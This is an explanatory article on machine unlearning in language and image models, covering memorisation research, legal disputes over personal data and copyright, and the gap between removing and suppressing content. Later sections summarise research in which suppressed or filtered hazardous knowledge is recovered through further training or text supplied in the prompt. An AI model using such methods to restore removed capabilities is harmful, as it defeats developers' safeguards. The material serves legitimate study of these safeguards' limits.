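# Unlearning sensitive or inappropriate content from foundation models

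## What does a trained model keep of its data, and what is unlearning?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain content, without retraining it from scratch. The content may be a person's private details, the text of a novel, hazardous technical knowledge or sexual imagery. Most current work concerns foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and the generators that turn text into pictures. Much of the early interest came from European data protection law, which gives people a right to demand erasure of their personal data.

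An invented example shows why unlearning is hard. Nora Velden repairs violins in Duluth. Several web pages say she was born there, and one lists her phone number, 555-0142. A company trains a language model on a copy of the web that includes these pages, and Nora asks the company to remove her number. In a customer database, an engineer could find her row and clear one field, but a language model has no rows to look up.

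### Parameters, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, mostly weights that set how strongly one part of the calculation affects another. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion parameters.

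During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program runs through an enormous body of text and compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that follows. The size of the error is the loss. The program works out which way each parameter should move to lower the loss, shifts them all by a small step, and goes on to the next batch. When Nora's page comes up, the step makes "Duluth" a little more probable after "Nora Velden was born in" by slightly changing a great many parameters. Later batches change the same parameters again for unrelated reasons. After training, the text is no longer needed. Some companies publish the parameters alone, and the result is called an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change.

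Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions.

### Memorisation and generalisation

Much of what a model keeps from its training data is general, such as grammar or the fact that many people live near where they were born. A model whose only information about Nora is that she has a shop in Duluth would have a fair chance of predicting her birthplace. But no rule predicts the last four digits of her phone number, so a model that reliably completes the number must store it in some form.

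Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this contrast in *How much do language models memorize?* They separate unintended memorisation, the information a model contains about its particular dataset, from generalisation, the information it contains about the process that generated the data. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. On random data, where there is nothing to generalise, memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorised until they reached that capacity, and then unintended memorisation fell as they began to generalise. A random seven-digit number carries about 23 bits, so by this estimate six or seven parameters could hold Nora's, though nothing in training confines it to a few identifiable parameters.

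A finite capacity means that a model trained on far more text than it can hold must lose most of the wording. It does not lose it evenly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved a window of 100 tokens along each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

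p = P(t₅₁ | t₁…t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁…t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁…t₉₉)

The product of fifty such probabilities is normally tiny. Even if a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the product is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted when p was at least 0.1%, which is an average of one success in a thousand tries.

By that measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled across Books3. But the extracted passages covered about 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book when given its opening words. The next table shows how much of two books the extracted passages cover at stricter thresholds, for three models whose training data included Books3.

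| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

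The control tests make it very unlikely that these were lucky guesses at predictable prose. For a novel published in 2025, after the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data, no passage had a probability of even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could complete only four short stretches of one Books3 title. All four were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible, that probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. Likewise, if Nora's number is also in an old business directory, removing her own page may change little.

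How much memorised text a test finds also depends on how much context the tester supplies. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. They therefore distinguish extraction, which is getting training text back in a model's output, from memorisation, which covers anything that someone could reconstruct by examining the model in any way. Because memorisation is broader, a failed extraction is weak evidence that the text is gone.

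### Why a fact has no single address

One reason a model has no separate row for each fact is that a network with more facts to encode than independent dimensions encodes them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Changing one direction can then disturb whatever else shares it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) bases its model of what language models remember on superposition, and treats the resulting interference as a noise floor that a fact must rise above to be recalled.

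A single fact may also rest on different parameters depending on how someone asks for it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 simple facts across 105 saved training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it had already mastered. The model failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this. In a second experiment, they searched other models for small groups of components used to retrieve one fact in only one format. In a typical set of results, switching off such a group cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats,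 and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Because the search favored groups with this specificity, the experiment shows that separable groups exist but gives less evidence about how much of the storage is separate. Even so, an engineer who blocks the question "What is Nora Velden's phone number?" may leave the fill-in-the-blank version working.

There is also contrary evidence. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that respond to one person or place however a prompt mentions it. For 131 of 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, reversing the activity of one such neuron impaired recall about that entity and left recall about others nearly intact. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tried. So a single neuron seems to control access to some knowledge, at least for famous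 names in one model. But it controls access to everything about the person. Blocking Nora's neuron, if she had one, would block recall of her birthplace along with her number, and both might still be stored in the model.

Claims about where a model stores a fact are also hard to check, because nobody knows the true location. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that try to locate knowledge, avoids this problem by fixing which parameters will store a fact before the model is trained on it. Its review of earlier work reports that successful unlearning did not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods had identified. The extent to which facts share structure also seems to matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that models with less overlap lost less of their other knowledge under three unlearning algorithms.

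### What unlearning asks for

If nobody can find the fact and delete it, unlearning needs another definition, and the usual one compares whole models. The forget set contains the examples whose content the model should lose, in this case the page with Nora's number. The retain set contains the examples whose content it should keep, such as the pages about her birthplace and, in principle, everything else. The retrained reference model is the model the developer would get by training from scratch without the forget set.

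Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write this as an optimisation. Let p* be the distribution of outputs that the reference model gives, and let D measure the distance between two distributions. Unlearning then looks for

pᵤ = arg min D(p, p*)

where p ranges over the output distributions that a given method can reach. Two demands follow. The new model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set, and it should answer everything else as well as before, a property that researchers call utility. The formula also rules out some crude solutions. A reference model that never saw the page with the number would still know where Nora was born, and if someone asked for her number it might invent a plausible one. A model that produces gibberish at the mention of her name has moved away from p*.

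Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, distinguish unlearning from pruning, which cuts parameters to make a network smaller without selecting which knowledge to remove, and from ordinary fine-tuning, which can suppress a behaviour but often damages unrelated abilities. The distinction from fine-tuning is unclear in practice, since many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual objective. Retraining without the unwanted data would meet the definition of unlearning perfectly, but it usually costs too much for today's largest models, so the reference model mostly exists in small experiments.

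One common way to compare the two models is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given example was in its training data. A model tends to have a lower loss on text it was trained on than on similar text it wasn't. If its loss on Nora's page is unusually low compared with its loss on invented pages of the same kind, the page was probably in the training data. After successful unlearning, this test should do no better than it does on the reference model. Membership inference can detect a trace too faint for extraction, because the tester only has to show that the page affected the model, not recover the number.

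### From fixed answers to open-ended text

The first unlearning methods worked on models in which the influence of each example was much easier to trace. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) showed how to remove one example from a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. The machine computes a weighted sum over its training examples, so each example has its own coefficient. The procedure lowers that coefficient to zero in steps and adjusts the others to keep the boundary optimal. The result is exactly the machine that training without the example would have produced. Cauwenberghs and Poggio called this decremental "unlearning". They wanted a fast way to estimate how well a classifier would do on new data, not a way to protect privacy. The estimate comes from leaving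 out each example in turn and testing the machine on it.

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" and today's motives for it in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems to forget data to protect privacy, to restore security after an attacker has planted bad training data, and to make the systems more useful. For example, a member of their laboratory lent a laptop to a friend who searched for a quiz show, and news about the show kept arriving even after the search record was gone.

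Their method puts a layer of sums between the data and the model. Take a filter that estimates how often spam contains the word "prize" by dividing two counts, N(prize, spam) / N(spam). To forget one spam message with that word, subtract one from each count:

(N(prize, spam) − 1) / (N(spam) − 1)

This produces exactly what retraining would, in much less time. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, unlearning took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. Cao and Yang measured "completeness", the share of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems gave the same prediction. Of their four systems, a recommender and two malware detectors scored 100%, and a spam filter scored 99.4%.

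Large neural networks do not fit this scheme well. Each training step starts from the parameters produced by all the earlier steps, so removing one example alters every step after it. Cao and Yang recognized this and proposed resuming training from the old solution. Their guarantee covers algorithms that converge to a single solution or could have started from the old one, and language model pretraining meets neither condition. Other researchers later split the training data into parts so that a deletion required retraining on only one part, but developers have to plan for this before training starts.

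The bigger change was in the outputs. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that unlearning may change a classifier's answer for a picture from "cat" to "dog", but the classifier still picks from the same fixed list. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10²⁵⁰ different passages of fifty tokens. Once models could produce text and images at that scale, people began to want certain content kept out of the outputs, as well as the influence of training examples removed. These are different goals and need different methods.

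This makes it harder to state what should be unlearned. "Nora's page" is a definite item in a dataset, but "Nora's phone number" might appear in the directory, in a customer's review, or in a photograph of her shop window. The problem is worse for loosely defined subjects, such as Bogen and colleagues' example of Spiderman. A forget set of official images would miss people in Halloween costumes, while one broad enough to cover every trace of him would also include comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

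The test is also harder for language models. Cao and Yang could run both systems on a sample of inputs and count matching labels. But two language models can give the same fact in different words, or different facts in similar words, and no list of questions covers every way of asking for a fact. Bogen and colleagues also note that a model retrained without a particular phone number might still generate it, from what it has learned about other phone numbers and numbers in general. If 555-0142 turns up once in a thousand of the unlearned model's answers, a tester has to know how often the reference model would have produced it by chance.

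## Why remove content after training rather than retrain or filter?

Leaving content out of the training data is the most direct way to keep it out of a model. Developers do filter their data, but they often learn only after training what they should have left out. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe two ways this happens: testers find that a finished model repeats private or creative text, or people ask the developer to withdraw their data when the model is already in use. The developer can then train a new model without the content, block the content in the old model's outputs, take the old model out of use, or change its parameters.

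Changing a model's parameters can serve either of two aims, and people who object to something in the model do not all want the same one. Removal ends the influence of chosen training data on the parameters. Suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in outputs, whether or not the parameters still hold it.

### Who objects to what

Requests to remove personal data usually come from the person concerned, and the target is small. Nora, for example, wants only her seven-digit phone number removed. Suppression would protect her from a stranger who asks a chatbot for the number, but it might not protect her from someone who downloads the model's parameters and works on them directly. It also would not satisfy her if she objects to the company holding the number at all.

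Authors, publishers and music companies often object to the copying done in training, which no change to the finished model can undo. Some would accept a licence fee instead of removal. A work such as a novel contains much more material to remove than a phone number, but a developer can at least list the files that contain it. That list would miss passages that other people quote elsewhere.

No owner requests the removal of hazardous knowledge, but developers and governments worry that it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. A developer can leave a particular paper on designing viruses out of the training data. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can learn general knowledge, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, from patterns across many documents, so there may be no single text to remove. Suppression is then more realistic than removal, though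 the model must still be useful to chemists.

Developers of image generators also want to prevent them from making sexual and violent pictures, most of which are lawful to own. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal to own, and they have turned up in training data. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web, and parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image generator. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that 3,226 entries were suspected abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the German non-profit that had compiled the list, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a version without 2,236 suspect links. Removing the links could not change the models that developers had already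 trained on the original list.

Bogen and colleagues single out child sexual abuse images as a case in which removal may be necessary, because possessing them is illegal. They add that removal would still not be sufficient. An image generator can produce new abuse imagery by combining what it learned from lawful pictures.

Unlearning is least suited to correcting false and outdated claims. If Nora moves her shop to St Paul, she wants the model to give the new address, not just stop giving the old one. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of change model editing, in which the developer chooses the new answer in advance. Unlearning has no such target answer. Some false claims also have no source to forget. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had told a man he had murdered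 two of his children. Nobody had accused him of any such crime, so there was presumably no document to put in a forget set.

### Does personal data remain in the model?

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to have a company erase their personal data, for example when they withdraw their consent or when the company had no lawful basis for using the data. Exceptions include some for research and for freedom of expression. If Nora's shop were in Dublin and no exception applied, she could demand that the company delete her page from its stored copy of the web. It is less clear that she could demand a change to the model. Machine learning researchers often assume she could, but Bogen and colleagues describe the question as "still very much up for debate".

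Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model contains no personal data, because it stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, and none of these relates to an identifiable person. It concluded that storing a model is therefore not data processing. On this view, Nora could assert her rights over the inputs and outputs of a chatbot built on the model, but not over the model itself. The authority also concluded that unlawful training does not by itself make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

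Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national regulators, took a different position in an opinion requested by the Irish regulator. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. Information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that only a machine can read it. So regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and the GDPR applies if it isn't.

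The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, against all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB also expects regulators to treat a publicly available model differently from one that only a company's employees can use, because an unknown number of people may try to extract data from the public one using unknown methods.

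The evidence on memorisation supports the EDPB's view that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Llama 3.1 70B contains only parameters, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted almost all of a novel from it. Splitting a phone number into tokens does not make it anonymous if the model can output those tokens in the right order.

In Hamburg's view, a reliable filter on the chatbot would satisfy any claim Nora could make. In the EDPB's view, regulators also have to consider direct access to the model, where the filter may be absent. The EDPB's opinion gives developers some reason to remove personal data even if they used it unlawfully in training, because the GDPR would not apply to the operation of a model that had since become truly anonymous. Deleting one person's number would not make the model anonymous. The EDPB also says that voluntary measures can count in a developer's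 favour, including techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data after training.

Regulators can also take stronger measures. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that they may impose fines or temporary limits, or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data. The EDPB accepts that a regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model if erasing part of the dataset is impossible and the order is proportionate.

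California's AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act so that its definition of personal information covers information in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. The amendment contains no procedure for deleting one person's information from such a system.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided that problem by ordering companies to delete entire models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms as well as the data. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required similar deletions over data collected from children. These companies' models had narrow purposes, and deleting a general language model would affect many more users.

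### Does the model contain a copy?

Copyright law raises a similar question, and in November 2025 two courts answered it differently within a week. On 4 November the High Court in London ruled on a claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. By then Getty had dropped its claims about training and about the generated images. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", and Getty still argued that the model was one because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

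The court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of parameters, could be an "article" under the statute, and both sides agreed that training had involved copying Getty's photographs. But the court held that the model was not an infringing copy because, on the evidence, it had never contained a copy of the photographs. The judge described the parameters as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). Getty won part of a separate trade mark claim because some generated images carried its watermark.

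On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. According to the extracts in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and did not think it needed to settle exactly how memorisation works. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the answer to the user. The court held that the exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the training itself.

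The court acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove data from a trained model, but still held the developer responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The law firm suggests that companies may need to combine internal rules, output filters, licences and retraining of later versions.

The same Munich court applied this reasoning to recorded music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, lists six songs at issue, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying them directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The court barred Suno from reproducing the songs or training on them without permission, and ordered it to disclose related profits.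 The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the court again treated memorisation in the model as infringement, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards detail but is still a copy of a picture or song.

This seems to conflict only partly with the Getty ruling, though The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, calls it a direct contradiction. Getty did not argue at trial that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, so the London court did not have to weigh evidence like the lyrics that GEMA produced. The two courts also applied different statutes.

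The evidence of memorisation that a plaintiff can bring depends on the book. In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued over books used to train Llama. According to Taylor Wessing, the court considered memorisation only as a possible source of market harm, found little proof of it, and did not examine whether the parameters were copies. The lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, wrote *Sandman Slim*, and Cooper and colleagues could extract almost none of it from Llama 3.1 70B. J. K. Rowling could have brought much better evidence with *Harry Potter*.

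None of the European rulings is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending when the Suno judgment came out. The Suno judgment can also be appealed. In London the judge allowed Getty to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week that Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers. The judges do not have to follow such advice.

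The appeals matter because unlearning may be more useful under one legal theory than the other. In the Munich case, whether the model infringes depends on whether it can reproduce the lyrics, so removing them could help. Getty argues on appeal that a model can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy. If that argument succeeds, infringement would depend on how the developer made the model, and later changes to its parameters might make no difference.

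### Retraining, filtering and deletion

Retraining without the unwanted data is the surest way to end its influence, but it is expensive for large models. Meta reported in its model card that training Llama 3.1 70B took 7.0 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $14 million, and a cluster of 16,000 chips would need about 18 days. The largest version, 405B, took 30.84 million GPU-hours, or about $62 million at the same price. These estimates leave out staff and failed attempts.

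No company will spend $14 million to delete one seven-digit number, and thousands of people might make requests like Nora's. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could collect requests and handle many in one run, though it might still have to retrain the same model many times. Most developers train new models anyway, and leaving Nora's page out of the next one would cost almost nothing, but her number would stay in the current model in the meantime.

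An output filter is much cheaper than retraining. It is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks listed content, so it doesn't change the model's abilities. But a filter that looks for 555-0142 may miss the number when the model spells it out in words, and the company has to keep some record of the number to look for it. Filters can also block the wrong thing. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

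A filter offers little protection once a company has released the parameters. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the filter out, sometimes by changing a single line of code. If the Munich court is right that the parameters contain a copy of the lyrics, a filter that stops the lyrics from reaching users still leaves that copy in place.

Deleting the model ends its use but also destroys everything lawful it learned. Bogen and colleagues consider this an extreme reading of Article 17 when one person has asked for erasure and the model has learned from thousands of others. Deletion is easier to defend when a company gathered much of the data unlawfully, as in the FTC's cases, or when the content is illegal to possess. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. But a developer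 cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded.

Unlearning is attractive because it might avoid the worst of these problems. A short round of fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Because the change is in the parameters, every copy of the updated model includes it, and nobody can switch it off like a filter, although further training may weaken it. The developer of an open-weight model has to make the change before release, since copies people have already downloaded keep the old parameters.

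### What developers say they do

In 2025, the German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Kontext dev, an open-weight model that generates and edits images. According to the model card, a document published with the model, the company filtered sexual content from the pretraining data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to filter known abuse images from the data for later training. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to inhibit certain behaviours and concepts, with the aim of preventing users from making abuse imagery or intimate images of people who had not consented.

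This is suppression, and the company presents it as one safeguard among several. It supplies filters with the model, and its licence requires users either to run them or to review the outputs by hand. As evidence that the safeguards work, the company reports that outside testers tried to produce forbidden images from text and uploaded pictures. It describes the model's resistance as very high, and higher than that of similar open-weight models. The card gives no success rates, so a reader can't tell how often the attempts failed, or how much of the resistance came from the fine-tuning rather than from the filtered data. Tests with prompts also don't show how the model would behave after a user had trained it further.

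*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), an article on the trade site Hypebot, reports that AI developers reassure hesitant musicians by telling them that they can always remove a song later. Chris Castle, who writes the blog MusicTechPolicy, rejects this claim and has set up an online collection of unlearning research to help musicians challenge it. He warns that a contractual promise to leave works out of future training does not prove that "an existing model has actually forgotten them".

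Houghton names no company that has made the claim and cites no test of it, so there is no particular model to examine. The critics also have an interest in the outcome, since Houghton recommends the research to musicians as a way to strengthen their case for consent and payment before training. The article compares unlearning a song to taking the eggs out of a baked cake. The comparison fairly describes how hard removal is, but it has little bearing on suppression, and a company may well be able to make its model much less likely to reproduce a particular song.

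Castle's distinction between future and existing models is the more useful point for a musician reading a contract. Any company can leave a song out of its next training run. For a model already on sale, the musician would need to know whether the company means removal, suppression or a filter, and whether anyone has tried to recover the song from it afterwards.

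## What would count as complete removal?

Suppose the company tells Nora that it has removed her phone number from its model. That might mean that the new model behaves like one trained without her page, that it never outputs the number, that nobody can recover the number from it, or that its parameters no longer hold the number. A model can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying another, and some are very hard to check.

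### Matching a retrained model

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for the comparison with a retrained reference model. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs on the same data give different parameters. The strict definition therefore compares distributions over models. Let U be the model that unlearning produces and R a model retrained without the forget set. Unlearning is exact if U and R have the same distribution. It is approximate, with tolerances ε and δ, if for every set S of possible models

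Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. A tester can make the same kind of comparison between the models' answers instead of their parameters.

This standard settles some questions that would otherwise be matters of opinion. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. Blocking the original problems would still leave the developer's model better at mathematics. Under the reference standard, the model must lose any ability it would not have had without those texts, however useful. But if the reference model can solve the original problems, the unlearned model should solve them too.

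The weakness is that a reference model may know, infer or guess the very thing that someone wanted gone.

### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can do:

1. Suppressing an output does not remove the training data behind it. A model that declines to give Nora's number may still hold it, and the number may still affect other answers. If a law requires removal of the data itself, suppression probably won't comply.

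2. Removing training data does not keep similar content out of the outputs. If a model retrained without Nora's page knows that her number begins with 555 and picks the last four digits at random, it will give 555-0142 about once in 10,000 answers. CommonCanvas, an image generator, provides a real case. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so it saw no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the licensed images included personal photographs, from places such as Disney World, in which he appears. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a figure that a court might well find too similar to Disney's.

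3. A model is not the same as its outputs, which also depend on the prompt. Suppose a company retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps the records of similar patients. A user who types in that patient's age and address may still get a correct inference about the patient's health.

4. Outputs are not the same as the uses people make of them. An innocuous detail about one chemical reaction may be the only thing missing from someone's recipe for a toxic molecule. Changing the model cannot control what that person does with the answer.

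5. Unlearning can have unintended consequences. Removing some facts may change the answers to seemingly unrelated questions. To stop a model from drawing anything close to Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to suppress other cartoon mice, to which Disney has no claim.

Most of these problems would remain even with a perfect algorithm. CommonCanvas is, in effect, a model retrained without the unlicensed pictures, and it still generates the mouse character. The argument is weaker on how much this matters in practice, because one picture shows that such outputs are possible but not how often they occur. For some purposes, a low enough rate would be acceptable.

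The strictest standard that a language model can meet by itself is also a low rate of output. The usual way of computing its predictions gives every possible token a probability above zero, so removal can at best make the model output the number very rarely. A model that refuses every question would come closest to never outputting it, but would be useless.

### What the parameters hold

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's parameters alone cannot prove which data produced them. Each training step uses the average effect of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average effect. A dishonest company could therefore replace each batch in its training log that contained Nora's page with a batch that doesn't contain it but moves the parameters in nearly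 the same way. The log would then describe a plausible training run that never used her page, even though the company had not changed the model.

Thudi and colleagues compare a trained model to a castle built from borrowed Lego. If one friend wants a block back and another has lent an identical spare, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle unchanged. They made similar substitutions of training data, to within a small error, on standard models and datasets. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, and that a company can at most show an auditor that it ran the right procedure.

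This is a strong objection to judging removal by how close the parameters are to those of a retrained model, but a weaker one to the everyday sense in which a model holds a phone number. If anyone can get 555-0142 out of the model far more often than by chance, the model holds it, regardless of what is in the log. Substitution would presumably also be harder for a number that appears on one page, because the replacement batches would have to teach the model the same digits.

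Internal tests can therefore show that a model still holds information, but they cannot easily show that the information is gone. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by finding features specific to the forgotten class in the middle layers and strengthening them while the model was running. With most of the methods, the model recognised the class again, so the information had still been there. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) adds that such tests must show that the revived detector distinguishes inputs that contain the feature from inputs that don't, not just that a suppressed output can be made larger.

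### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A different problem with claiming that nobody can recover the content is that users can supply it themselves. Language models can learn a task or concept from a description in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that such learning can restore a forgotten ability even after exact unlearning.

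Their example uses animals. A model knows six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. A developer who wants no reasoning about tigers removes the concept perfectly. But the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can describe a tiger in terms of what is left, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and X the forbidden question, then

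M(X) ≈ M′(description + X)

To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the features, and the model would lose its knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters on prompts and answers, but that these filters will be limited because the meaning of a request depends on its context.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, so these models are close to true reference models for that subject. They did poorly on questions about it, but did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject blocked this use of the abstract, but no defence held once the researchers combined further training with the abstracts.

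How serious this is depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Bogen and colleagues counter that a novice with a recipe may need a model to explain the difficult steps. The problem mostly disappears for privacy, because a user who types Nora's number into the prompt has not learned it from the model. Shumailov and colleagues leave unlearning for privacy out of their argument.

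Nora may want the model to use what she types. If she pastes her number into a chatbot and asks for a flyer, the number should appear on the flyer. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on invented author biographies, then put the forgotten facts in the prompt. On the small model Gemma-2B-IT, the methods reduced answer quality by 15.5% to 100%. One method produced nonsense syllables even though the prompt contained the correct answer. Peng and colleagues then added a training term that keeps the model close to its original answers whenever the prompt contains the facts. For three methods on that model, the average score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, while forgetting barely changed when the facts were not in the prompt.

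A model's ability to use removed information when it appears in a prompt is a weakness if the unlearning is meant for safety, but a requirement if it is meant for privacy. The reference standard supports keeping this ability, since a model that had never seen the biographies could still read them in a prompt, so blocking it goes beyond removal.

Some systems also supply such material automatically. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats clearing an AI agent's memory as a separate task from deleting training data or suppressing an answer. If a chatbot saved Nora's number in its notes during an earlier conversation, changing the model's parameters will not delete the note.

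### Unlearning and untraining

The tiger and the phone number also differ in what the developer wants the model to forget. One is a concept that runs through many examples, and the other is an item on a particular page. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate names for the two goals. Untraining reverses the effect of training on the examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their sense, treats those examples as samples of a wider behaviour or concept, and removes all of it. If D is the training data, S the forget set and S* every example in D of the same concept, the two reference models are:

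- untraining: a model trained on D without S
- unlearning: a model trained on D without S*

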